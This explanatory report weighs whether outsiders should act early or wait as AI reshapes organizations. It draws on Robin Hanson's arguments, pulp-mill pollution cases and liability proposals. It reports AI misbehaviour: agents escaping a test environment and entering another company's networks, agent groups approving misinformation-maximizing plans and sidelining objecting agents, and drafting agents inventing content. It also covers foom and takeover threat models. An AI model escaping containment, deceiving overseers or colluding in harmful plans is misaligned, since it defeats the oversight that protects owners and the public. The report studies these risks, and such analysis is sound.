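# Act early or wait: when outsiders should concern themselves with what AI does to organizations

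## Outside control of organizations and the question of timing

Firms, government agencies and states affect many people who have no part in running them. These outsiders mostly cannot give an organization orders, but they can sue it, stop buying from it, shame it, or vote for politicians who promise to restrain it. In most countries, most of the time, this has worked tolerably well. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change how organizations work inside, for instance by replacing staff with software, and these restraints may then work less well. People disagree about whether outsiders should start to respond now, while the change is at an early stage, or wait until they understand it better.

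Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the case for later in August 2017 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that AI may give organizations new internal structures, and that whoever introduces them should worry about losing control of the result. He did not see why anybody else should worry much, least of all decades or centuries ahead. Most organizations are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, yet they stay largely under control. And since people understand so little about the design and motives of future AI systems, why not mostly wait and deal with the problems as they come? He made an exception for "foom", a word he shares with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for one small AI project rapidly becoming more powerful than the rest of the world together. Short of that he saw no hurry, and in 2022 he put the question again in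 *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*

Hanson contrasts the people inside an organization with "the rest of us." In this report, insiders are those who create, own, run or staff an organization, and outsiders are everyone else its conduct can affect, including governments and the public. Some people are both, such as a mill worker who lives downwind of the mill. Hanson's usage is slightly different, since he lists voting stock among outsiders' means of control, while this report counts shareholders as insiders. Outside control means the ways outsiders restrain organizations, and Hanson names law, competition, social norms and politics.

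Organizational risk is the risk that AI changes how an organization works inside in ways that leave outsiders unable to control it. This is narrower than the risk that AI does damage. If a company hands its main decisions to a bad AI system and goes bankrupt, the owners lose their money, but outside control is no weaker. If the company injures its neighbours and a court makes it pay, outside control has worked.

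### How outsiders restrain a firm that pollutes

Hanson claims that the four controls mostly work without outsiders approving what an organization does or knowing its motives. A polluting firm is a good test of this claim because the harm is real and the firm usually knows far more about it than anyone else. Pulp mills that bleach with chlorine discharge chlorinated compounds, including dioxin, which is very toxic and long-lasting. In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 such mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through about 70 interviews with managers, regulators and activists.

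The law controls polluting firms through discharge permits and penalties for exceeding them. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's *Basic Information on Enforcement* explains that civil liability under American environmental statutes is strict, which means that a firm is liable for a violation whether or not it knew about the rule. The government has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. It can then collect a penalty meant to take back what the firm gained by polluting, and obtain an order to install the missing equipment. The polluter's state of mind matters only in criminal cases, and most of those depend on whether the firm knew the facts, rather than on its motives.

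A permit is a kind of advance approval, so Hanson needs the qualifier "mostly". But the permit only limits what the mill may discharge, and its operators still decide how to run it.

Enforcing the law against one firm can also change how other firms behave. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, and mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that had. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no effect that they could detect. Regulators inspected each mill roughly once a year and otherwise relied on monthly figures that the mills reported themselves. This self-reporting is a weakness in the data, though Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of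 strategic misreporting and found none.

Competition restrains a mill when its buyers care how it makes its pulp and can go elsewhere. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace organized a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, and some customers began to demand chlorine-free pulp from Canadian producers. None of them needed to know what Canadian managers were thinking. Competition can also discourage environmental improvements. Pulp is a crowded business with thin and irregular profits, and Gunningham and colleagues found that environmental managers had to fight for every costly improvement.

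Social norms influenced companies more than one might expect. One mill spent 13 million dollars on odor control that no law required because the neighbours complained, and complaints fell from over 300 a year to about 50 so far in the year of the interview. At another company, executives traced their change of heart to the day Greenpeace activists climbed the head office and hung a banner from it. These accounts are only suggestive, because the interviewers could not measure the strength of such pressure and managers have reason to describe themselves as good neighbours. But one mill with a long record of damaging its estuary refused to talk to local groups, apparently on orders from head office.

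Outsiders can use politics to change the rules that organizations must follow. In November 1988 dioxins turned up in shellfish near a mill in British Columbia. Protests followed, and within a year the province had tightened its limits on conventional pollutants and raised its fines. In 1991 it adopted a rule requiring mills to eliminate chlorinated organic discharges by the end of 2002. Between 1991 and 1998 those discharges fell from between 0.6 and 6.0 kilograms per ton of pulp to between 0.2 and about 0.7. The fall was much steeper than in the United States, which had no such rule, but American mills also sold less to Europe, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the boycott. Probably no comparison could, because the protests produced the rule and the prospect of further rules gave the protests some of their force.

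So outsiders restrained these mills while knowing little about their internal workings, though they did have to know about the dioxin. Outside control can work without motives or approval, but somebody has to notice the effects. Restraint weakens where nobody is looking. Under the American Clean Air Act, some monitors sample the air only one day in six, and Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air in those places is significantly worse on the other five. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports similar findings from analyses that EPA's inspector general published in September 2025. When some monitors that record daily went down, soot rose by about 4 percent, and at sites that sample every third day the rise was 9 percent.

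### Three pictures of the change

What would it look like for AI to alter an organization's insides? Three cases recur through the dispute.

A firm could be staffed mostly by AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little instruction. A group of such agents that have different roles and communicate to reach a common goal is called an AI organization. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) imagines one that trades shares. By noon on its first day, it holds large stakes in a dozen companies and is illegally using inside knowledge to trade ahead of others. Its human owners are anonymous, and the authorities find nobody to hold accountable. Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, points out that regulators assume they can identify who made a decision, compel that person to comply, and do so within a jurisdiction.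 He chose an extreme case that breaks all of these assumptions at once. Most of them would still hold for a registered company with a known address and a largely artificial workforce, which seems more likely to appear first.

Another case is a public agency that lets software make its decisions. In a second 2017 post, *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson gives the example of citizens who let an AI system tell their police whom to jail. They may then suffer in jail, or from crimes that the system fails to discourage. He treats this as a local misfortune, comparable to a dating service that arranges bad dates. The comparison leaves out that suspects, unlike the dating service's customers, cannot switch to another police force, so outside control has to come from law, norms and politics.

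The remaining case is an AI developer that keeps its best system for its own use. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a system within its own organization, before or without public release. It has already begun in at least one form. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that engineers at some leading laboratories say current AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next ones. Suppose a developer then stopped selling the best of these systems and used them to do its research, plan its strategy and draft its communications with government. Customers could no longer refuse to buy those systems, and outside researchers could no longer test them.

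These organizations may not be doing any harm, and outsiders may not be able to tell what is happening inside them. The mill's neighbours could smell it, but an agency that has handed its judgment to software may send out the same letters as before, and a developer's office may look like any other from the street.

### What "acting early" can mean

People disagree partly because "outside control" covers measures that differ widely in cost and in how hard they are to undo.

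The mildest step is to study how AI organizations behave and what might control them. If the work turns out to be useless, the researchers have lost their time. Gathering information from organizations goes further because it places duties on them. Winter and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish facts about their systems, from reporting requirements, which make them give information to a government agency in confidence. They would add legal protection for employees who warn the authorities of a serious danger.

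Building capacity means giving public bodies the staff, secure testing facilities and legal powers they would need to act, without yet acting. Binding rules constrain what organizations do. Examples include a licensing regime that forbids a system until its maker has proved it safe, and the "kill switch" that Benedict wants regulators to hold over autonomous trading organizations. Some proposals fall in between, such as a rule that legislators write now but that takes effect only if a specified event occurs.

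The positions overlap more when each measure is considered separately. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on information and capacity, but they oppose strict binding rules at this stage. Hanson doubts the value even of study, since he thinks there is little to learn about controlling systems that do not yet exist. Yet his second 2017 post recommends that people who want to do something now either save their money for later or work on making general institutions of control more robust. Improving those institutions would ordinarily count as early action, though it isn't aimed at AI. A person can therefore agree with Hanson about licensing and disagree with him about reporting, and an argument against "acting early" proves very little unless it specifies the measure.

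### A condition for waiting

Waiting, in Hanson's sense, does not mean doing nothing for ever. It means responding once real problems appear. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a response that starts then can still arrive in time, and the following condition, which is this reference's own device and not a formula of Hanson's or his critics', puts the point compactly. Waiting is safe only if

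$$D + R < W.$$

- $D$, the detection delay, is the time between a real change in an organization and outsiders' recognizing it.
- $R$, the response time, is the time outsiders need, once they have recognized a problem, to put a working remedy in place.
- $W$, the window, is the time between the real change and the point at which reversing it becomes prohibitively costly.

$D$ and $W$ start at the same moment, whether or not anyone notices, and $R$ starts only when $D$ ends. For the mill, $D$ covers the time when dioxin was going into the water and nobody outside had found it, and $R$ covers the protests, the rule-making and the refitting of the plant. $W$ was evidently long enough in the case of the discharges, since mills could change how they bleached.

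Even if the condition is met, people may suffer harm during the wait that no later remedy can repair. If it is not met, an early measure may still be unjustified, since a bad rule can be worse than a late one. The formula also omits the date when the change begins. If that date is far off, outsiders have years to shorten $D$ and $R$ before either starts to run, and they need not begin today.

Early reporting duties and whistleblower protection shorten $D$, while capacity shortens $R$. A binding rule might lengthen $W$ if it requires an organization to remain able to return to its former arrangements. Law can also reduce the harm of acting late. According to EPA's *Superfund Liability*, the American Superfund statute of 1980 makes firms pay for cleaning up hazardous waste even where they acted before the statute existed. But retroactive liability helps only while a court can still find and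 compel a responsible party, and the worry about organizational risk is that a court might be unable to do so.

Hanson's confidence rests largely on a short $D$. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and that for most problems one should wait until they show themselves "in a substantial form", though he allowed that there could be exceptions. Winter and Bullock worry more about $R$. They argue that recruiting experts and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that begins once the risks are unmistakable will probably miss the decisive period. On $W$, Hanson concedes that the design features of a new system often become entrenched, and that this is the main reason better controls get harder to add later. But he argues that people can pay even a large cost of change if control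 matters enough. How large that cost gets, and how quickly, is an empirical question, and "prohibitively" in the definition of $W$ has no meaning until someone specifies who would pay.

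## The argument for waiting

Hanson's confidence that trouble will show itself in time is one step in a longer argument, which he set out in pieces in his two posts of 2017 and in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He did not number the steps. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. When an organization slips out of control, its insiders lose first and most, so they have reason to guard against it.
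2. Law, competition, social norms and politics already restrain organizations that are stronger and smarter than any individual.
3. When control does fail, the damage stays mostly local.
4. People know too little about the design and use of future AI systems to prepare for them in detail.
5. Most improvements in control come after people have watched real systems misbehave.
6. Resources saved now will grow, and people can spend them later, when they know more.

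He concludes that outsiders should mostly wait, and his argument has two halves. First, if insiders are careful, existing controls hold and damage stays local, outsiders face little danger. Second, if nobody can prepare for systems that nobody has seen, and savings grow in the meantime, early effort achieves little even where the danger is real. Either half would largely justify delay on its own, so an opponent has to weaken both.

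### Whose losses insiders guard against

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson gave the example of a taxi firm that hires an AI system to do its scheduling. If the system stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. Hanson granted that an AI system that runs the whole firm and stops answering to investors, or one that runs an army and stops answering to its government, might do substantial damage before anyone could cut off its supplies. But he argued that owners and governments have long had to guard against coups by human managers and officers, and that one owner's failure does not much threaten other owners.

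Insiders, however, guard against their own losses, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. The failure would cost insiders $100 million and outsiders $900 million. The precaution saves insiders $1 million on average, which is less than it costs, so they skip it. But it saves insiders and outsiders together $10 million on average, five times its cost.

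Hanson's answer is liability. He accepts that people care when others lose control of cars, planes or nuclear power plants, since bystanders may get hurt, but he thinks they care much less once those others can show that they would pay for the harm. In the example, the firm would have good reason to buy the precaution if a court would make it pay the full 900 million. But if the firm is worth only 150 million, its owners cannot lose more than that. The precaution then saves them at most 1.5 million, so they skip it again.

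Hanson saw this problem too. In *Foom Liability*, a post of 2023, he proposed that AI owners should carry compulsory insurance for harms larger than their wealth, and that they should pay whether or not they had been careful, as the law already requires of people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He also proposed extra damages according to a formula:

$$\text{damages} = (M + H)\,F^{N}.$$

Here $H$ is the harm to the victims, and $M$ (above zero) and $F$ (above one) are numbers that lawmakers choose. $N$ counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm, including the system improving itself, deceiving people on purpose or fighting its owners for control, and the owners monitoring it negligently. With $M$ at 1 million dollars, $F$ at 2 and three conditions present, a harm of 10 million dollars would cost the owner 88 million. The idea is that near misses should be much more common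 than catastrophes, so an owner who fears paying for a near miss will also take care to avoid a catastrophe, after which there might be nobody left to sue. Yudkowsky, who agrees with Hanson about little else here, said he could see such a regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide. In the AXRP podcast interview *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil compares Hanson's scheme with his own plan to let people sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic.

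This reply concedes part of the case for acting early. Nobody can insure against an accident that has already happened, so lawmakers have to impose the insurance duty beforehand. Hanson designed this remedy for bystanders to cost little if the danger turns out to be small, but it works only for harms that a court can value and trace to an owner.

Liability aside, insiders may harm outsiders while fully controlling their organization. The managers of the pulp mills knew what their mills discharged. Similarly, an owner whose AI agents mislead a regulator on the owner's orders is still in control of the organization. In such cases the insiders' vigilance does not protect outsiders, whose protection depends entirely on outside control.

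Even honest insiders watch some things more closely than others. In the discussion under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson from March 2023, one commenter argued that businesses track revenue in enough detail to soon notice customers leaving. Another, who writes software, answered that companies catch faults in payment and registration because they watch those closely, but that their coverage is very patchy elsewhere. A fault that costs the company no revenue might go unnoticed for a long time.

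In July 2026 insiders lost control of their AI agents, and an outsider was affected. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's internal testing environment, got onto the open internet and entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. OpenAI had plenty of reason to keep its agents contained but failed to do so. The newsletter *The Agents are Escaping* responded to the break-in by asking who will be liable when agents do real damage. Hanson could fairly reply that this was a local failure, since the agents kept running on OpenAI's computers, and that liability is what he recommended.

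### How far a failure spreads

Hanson's belief that failures stay local depends on what kind of work the AI does. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, he expects most future software to have narrow tasks, where the main risks are that it does the job badly or that someone hostile takes it over. Software that does a narrow job very well does no extra harm. He thinks a capable system pursuing the wrong goal is dangerous mainly in work with a wide scope, such as investment, management, law and governance.

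This is sensible, but it offers little reassurance about organizational risk, which arises in exactly those wide tasks. Hanson admits that organizations with wide tasks can drift, so that they look responsive while working mainly to perpetuate themselves. He says the people who started and joined them suffer most, which is plausible for a club or a partnership. But when a tax office or a police force drifts, the people who suffer most are probably those who have to deal with it, few of whom chose to.

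He concedes that coordination has been spreading over larger areas for a long time, so "local" failures get bigger, and he calls this a modest reason for everyone to grow slowly more concerned. He also concedes that wars and revolutions may come faster in a faster economy. People who do not speed up with it face larger risks unless they find allies who do.

Failures could also stop being local if many organizations bought the same system. A thousand firms with different managers seldom make the same mistake in the same week, but they might if they all relied on one supplier's software. In 2022, Hanson pictured many competing suppliers with similar abilities and prices. In that world, a firm can drop a bad supplier, and an outsider can hire an AI adviser about as good as the other side's. Neither would be true if one developer kept a much better system for internal use.

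The same assumption supports Hanson's view that existing controls will hold. He reasons that organizations run by software will need protection from one another, and will get it from variations on law, property rights and constitutions because these are robust and already in place. A law that stops software from stealing from other software may also stop it from stealing from people. Hanson claims only that people can hope to be "at least modestly protected in the short run", and only if they can share the use of these systems. Even if powerful organizations obey rules among themselves, outsiders may not be able to invoke those rules, as was the case for the subjects of many well-ordered empires.

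### Planning from the year 1000

The second half of Hanson's argument, made mostly by analogy, is that early work is of little use. People could have thought hard a hundred thousand years ago about how to control rulers with simple hierarchies of command, or a thousand years ago about how to control complex firms and government agencies. He thinks they would have achieved very little, and that starting once such organizations existed was not at all too late. Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, drew the same lesson using the year 1500.

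Humanity eventually found ways to restrain kings, but before it did, a great many people lived and died under a hierarchy they had not designed and mostly could not leave. Even if waiting does not make it too late for humanity to act, it can be too late for the people who live through the delay. They may suffer a lot of harm, and a person deciding whether to act now may care about them.

In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson gives another version of the argument, aimed at people who want to build a research field early. His example is asking people in the year 1000 to start a field on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He thinks it makes sense to build a field only just before you need it, so the time it takes to build should roughly match the time that remains. If the two differ by a factor of ten or a thousand, he considers the effort "crazy".

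That seems right as a rule, but the analogy assumes the very distance that is in dispute. If the systems in question are a thousand years away, nobody should start a field today, and if they are ten years away and a field takes ten years, then today is the day. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a similar complaint. Its author accepts the comparison with 1500 as far as the difficulty of control goes, but believes that the decisive events will come within a decade or two, which nobody in 1500 could have said about modern firms. (The reply is about human extinction, but the point about dates applies just as well to organizations.)

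Hanson also has a more direct reason to think early work is weak. He doubts that anyone can go through everything that might break without a particular design to examine. Engineers can do this for a nuclear plant, pipe by pipe, because they have its design. People could also wait for car crashes before working on car safety, since each crash was small and there were plenty to learn from.

This argument is in tension with his claim about existing controls. If outsiders can mostly restrain an organization without knowing its motives, ignorance about the insides of future AI systems is no great obstacle to strengthening outside control now. People can set up a court, an inspectorate or a channel for complaints without knowing how the software works. His point about ignorance is strongest against attempts to design controls into systems that do not exist yet, and much weaker against measures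 that work from outside. His advice to improve general institutions suggests that he partly agrees.

Even if Hanson is right that most control improvements follow experience, a few early ones could still matter a great deal. He gives the example of weapons. Once rivals realize they could build a certain kind, they may all do better to agree by treaty not to build it. He regards such cases as unusual. A first serious failure that nobody can reverse would defeat his claim, because there would be no second system on which to apply the lesson.

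In 2019 Hanson was happy for people to work on concrete problems they already faced, such as hackers and deepfakes. Experience has accumulated since then, and agents that break out of a test environment now belong on that list. For systems that already exist, this premise is no longer a reason to wait.

He always wanted some people to think about the more remote problems, since somebody has to know enough to ask whether it is time to start. He suggested that a dozen could be fine and a hundred probably enough, and said it might be time to set up a system for tracking when to begin. His complaint was more that far too large a share of the people willing to think seriously about the future were thinking about AI.

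### What saved money buys

People who spend money on analysis today cannot invest it. Hanson does not attach a rate of return to this point, but it is easy to see how it works with one. At 5 percent a year after inflation,

$$1.05^{40} \approx 7.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.05^{5} \approx 1.3.$$

So a dollar of research today has to do as much good as 7 dollars of later research if the alternative is to spend the money in 40 years, but only as much as about 1.3 dollars if the alternative is to spend it in five. The first requirement looks very hard to meet, since later researchers would also know more about the systems they were studying. A modest advantage in starting early might be enough to meet the second.

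The 40-year figure is sensitive to the rate, falling to 2.2 at 2 percent. It also falls if what one wants to buy gets more expensive. For example, if researchers' pay rises 2 percent a year faster than other prices, money invested at 5 percent buys only about 3.2 times as much of their work after 40 years. Neither effect matters much over five years.

Money also cannot buy everything that early work provides. If it takes ten years to train specialists and watch how AI organizations behave, a fund that has grown sevenfold will not reduce that to two. Savings can therefore shorten the response time $R$ only down to some minimum. Early work may also earn its own return, since the first people in a field teach others and their results save later researchers time. If that return matches the market's, saving has no advantage.

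Those who choose to wait may also fail to save the money. A foundation might save it, but a legislature that declines to fund an inspectorate this year will probably not set the money aside for inspectors in 2066.

Finally, the calculation applies to spending. It is a strong argument against a large research budget for remote problems, but a weaker one against a rule that requires companies to report incidents. Delaying the rule saves companies the cost of complying but loses the reports they would have filed.

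### The exceptions, and why lumpiness matters

Hanson grants that two things could justify acting early. One is foom. As he describes it, a small team finds an innovation that makes its AI system much better, the improved system finds further innovations, and other teams do not keep up. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or improving itself. The usual controls then fail because they rely on the rest of the world being stronger than the offender. Nobody can predict when or where this will start, so the only safe time to prepare is beforehand.

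The likelihood of foom depends on lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps. Hanson illustrated this to AI Impacts with a technology that is 200 years away on average. If it will arrive in a single jump at an unpredictable time, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, which he thought high enough that "we better do something", and about a 5 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If progress consists of many small steps, the technology will take 200 years, give or take 10 percent, so it won't arrive next year.

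A simple model gives the same numbers. Suppose the technology needs $n$ steps, one after the other, each as unpredictable as the single jump but with an average length of $200/n$ years. The total still averages 200 years, but its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

$$\frac{200}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{years}.$$

With one step, that is 200 years. With 100 steps it is 20 years, which is Hanson's 10 percent, and the chance of finishing all 100 within ten years is practically nil. But this assumes that people know how many steps remain. If they have already taken 95 of the 100 without realizing it, the rest will take ten years on average. Smooth progress gives warning only if people can tell how far along they are. Hanson relied on experienced researchers to judge this, and in 2019 they were telling him that they were not close.

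His evidence that progress is not very lumpy comes from innovation in general. The most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and this holds about equally in every academic field. Each year's best locomotive has improved fairly smoothly on the last since around 1800. He also recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, was on trend when plotted against computing power, though it looked like a jump when plotted against time. He wrote in 2022 that large jumps do happen within narrow technologies but average out over something as broad as "mental tasks".

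Citations are a rather indirect measure, since they count how often academics mention a paper, not how much it improved performance. Hanson himself said it would be better to run experiments that vary a system's basic design separately from the effort put into it. Foom is very unlikely if a better design improves performance by 10 percent, but if it improves performance by a factor of 100, one team could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

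The other exception is people who want the present generation to keep tight control over all future ones. They cannot wait, because their successors will be in charge by the time the problem appears. Hanson thinks such control is very hard to achieve and not obviously worth the effort, since every generation so far has lost control to the next. He adds that these people should worry about every source of change, not only AI.

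These may not be the only exceptions. In 2022 he asked why early efforts to design controls for AI would be especially valuable if progress is not unusually lumpy. One reply, on a discussion page titled *Linkpost*, was that lumpiness is only one of people's reasons for worrying about AI coups. The condition for waiting gives another reason. Foom makes the window $W$ extremely short, but $D + R$ can exceed $W$ without any jump. If outsiders take two years to recognize a change and ten years to respond, and the change becomes irreversible in eight years, their response will come too late, however smoothly the change proceeds.

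Hanson made his most specific claim about timing in the March 2023 post. Extrapolating from earlier transformations of the world economy, he expects another in the next few centuries, probably driven by AI and lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. He thought a decade was "plenty of time" to notice problems with AI through the standard ways of testing large computer systems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that he gives no rule for when one can extend such a trend, and there are very few past transformations to extend it from.

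Hanson describes insiders noticing a problem, since the people who test large computer systems are mostly the people who own them. If he is right that the transition will last a decade, outsiders have to detect and respond to problems within the same ten years, or sooner if arrangements become hard to change before the transition ends. He adds that another transition, to still faster growth, might plausibly follow within a year or two.

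## Whether law, competition, norms and politics keep working

Hanson says that existing controls already restrain organizations stronger than any individual, but the organizations he describes are made up of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that these controls would work on organizations that no longer need people. In their account, people keep firms and states roughly in line with human interests partly by acting deliberately, such as by voting, striking or buying from somebody else. But firms and states also cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have had to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI systems did the work, the dependence would disappear and deliberate action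 would have less effect too. They call the result gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems.

Their paper concerns humanity as a whole and warns of possible extinction. For organizational risk, it is enough to make the smaller claim that each of Hanson's four controls depends on something AI could remove.

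### Law

Enforcing the law against an organization requires someone to answer for what it did and evidence that it did it. The first requirement does not seem much harder to meet when a firm is staffed mostly by AI agents, because the firm still has a name, a bank account and usually directors. Strict liability suits such a firm fairly well, since nobody has to prove what the software intended.

A company with no people in it would be harder to deal with. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in the 2010s that existing law may allow one. Somebody founds a limited liability company, adopts an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and resigns as its only member. Some American statutes dissolve a company after a set period without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. The program would not become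 a legal person, but through the company it could in effect own property and sign contracts. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, answer that legislators wrote these statutes for companies with members and that courts are unlikely to read them otherwise.

The dispute may matter less for outside control than it seems. A company without members still needs a bank and somebody to rent it computers, and a court can give orders to both. Legislators can also amend the statute to close the gap. Benedict's trading organization is more worrying because its owners are hiding, but owners can already hide behind shell companies.

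Courts may find it harder to get usable evidence about decisions made by AI systems. A court can question an official about a decision and judge whether the answer makes sense. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems may come to draft, interpret and apply laws in a volume and at a level of complexity that people cannot follow. Checking one system's decisions might then require another system. They also point out that a firm that employs people has to obey rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes, while AI labour faces few equivalents. So a firm can legally avoid a large body of law by replacing its staff with AI.

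On the other hand, AI agents put a lot in writing. Researchers who study groups of them can read every message the agents sent one another, which no human firm allows its inspectors to do. If legislators made firms keep such records and hand them over, courts could have better evidence than they have now. This assumes that inspectors have software good enough to read the records, and that the messages reflect what the agents are doing. Neither is certain, but investigators of human firms have a similar problem with emails and testimony.

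### Competition

Competition restrains a firm when its customers can leave and have somewhere to go, but it discourages carelessness only when the carelessness harms those customers. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will mainly push firms to give up human oversight, because as AI systems get better at investment, purchasing and planning, a firm that insists on close oversight will fall behind firms that hand control to AI. Suppose human review of decisions adds 4 percent to a firm's costs in a trade where profits are 5 percent of sales. A rival that drops the review can cut its prices, and customers who see the price but not the review will go to the rival.

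Customers also need money. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American output, and pay has made up around 60 percent for over a century. If pay fell steeply and nothing replaced it, a growing share of a firm's sales would go to other firms and their AI systems, and a consumer boycott would threaten less of its income. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which people stay prosperous through shares or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces.

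Organizations may also lose their rivals. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that human organizations tend to stop growing at a certain size because hiring and coordinating many people is hard. An organization can copy AI workers as fast as it can pay for computing power. Hadshar asked listeners to imagine some companies growing to ten or a hundred times their size while the others stay as they are. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, an essay discussed below, Wei Dai wrote that firms managed by AI might merge much more readily than human ones, since their managers could become copies of each other. A country that prohibited such mergers might lose ground to one that allowed them.

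But copying can also help small firms. If several developers sell systems of similar quality, a new firm can acquire a skilled workforce in a day, and customers should find it easier to leave an old one. Competition authorities have blocked mergers for over a century and can continue to. So competition probably still works as a control wherever the best systems are for sale, and weakens if one developer keeps a much better system for itself.

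### Social norms, and staff who refuse

Neighbours can still complain about an automated mill, and its owners may still care what the town thinks. But norms also restrain organizations through employees who refuse an order or report it. Hadshar notes that anybody who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs many other people to go along with it. This limits how far the project can depart from what those people will accept, and she expects AI to remove the limit.

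AI agents can also refuse, and developers train them to turn down harmful or illegal requests. If that training worked as well in groups, a firm staffed by such agents might even be more scrupulous than one staffed by people. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training works as well in groups in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

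The researchers set 12 tasks. Ten went to a simulated consultancy, in which AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each scenario on a large enforcement action by an American federal agency. One client, for example, wants to raise the profits of a regional bank, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks went to a simulated software team. One was to build a news recommender that gets as many views as possible, using a collection in which false stories tend to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

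A single agent running on the same model also did each task. For the consulting tasks, the researchers told it to imagine a discussion among members of a consultancy, so it too had several points of view to draw on. An AI grader then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, which here means following the rules Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, the researchers counted how many false articles it recommended and how many sepsis cases it missed.

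With the model Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations served the client better than single agents did but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents more often declined to write the proposal, which earns a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. An AI grader might simply reward cautious wording, so the team also had people rate 74 proposals, without knowing their origin, by what would happen if the client carried them out. They too rated the organizations' proposals as less ethical, by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the AI grader.

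The agents' messages suggest two reasons. When a manager split up the work, an agent that only had to project revenues or search the web tended not to consider who might get hurt. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had built a fairly balanced ranking method approved without comment a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation. A human employee who is shut out after objecting can resign or go to a newspaper, but the objecting agents were left out and the proposal went ahead.

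The result does not hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for working in a group, such as sending emails in the right format, and did much better at the business tasks alone. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models by OpenAI's own published rules, they found gaps in only some scenarios.

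They also repeated the experiment with a newer Claude model, Opus 4.5. The table shows single agents' advantage on ethics, with all scores converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap between single agents and organizations nearly vanished in two settings within one model generation. In the third, both improved by about the same amount, so the gap remained. All five models date from 2025, and today's may not behave the same way. The study is better evidence that a group can behave worse than its members than of how often this happens.

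The firms were also simulated, with no courts, customers or reputations to consider, so the experiment could not show whether outside control works. It also did not include a human consultancy for comparison. The ten consulting scenarios were based on cases in which regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law, and human staff had evidently not prevented the conduct. AI organizations could therefore behave worse than single agents without behaving worse than the firms they replace.

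How an organization divides its work can also make it more reliable. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes documents. One agent drafts the text, another checks its claims against the sources, and a third, which the software prevents from seeing the sources, judges the argument. A draft has to satisfy both reviewers. Over 474 small tasks, the checking agent classed 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Projects that succeeded took 4.3 rounds on average, and quality scores rose by 79 percent between the first draft and the accepted one. In one case, the system was asked to write a literature review from raw search transcripts alone, which it could not do honestly. Over five rounds it went from inventing content to refusing and suggesting alternatives, without being instructed to refuse.

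Waites describes these findings as observations from a working system and does not claim to have run a controlled experiment. He used one family of models and discloses at the start that the system drafted the paper about itself. About 31 percent of projects were never completed, and the quality figure covers only accepted drafts. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from separating the roles and how much from trying several times.

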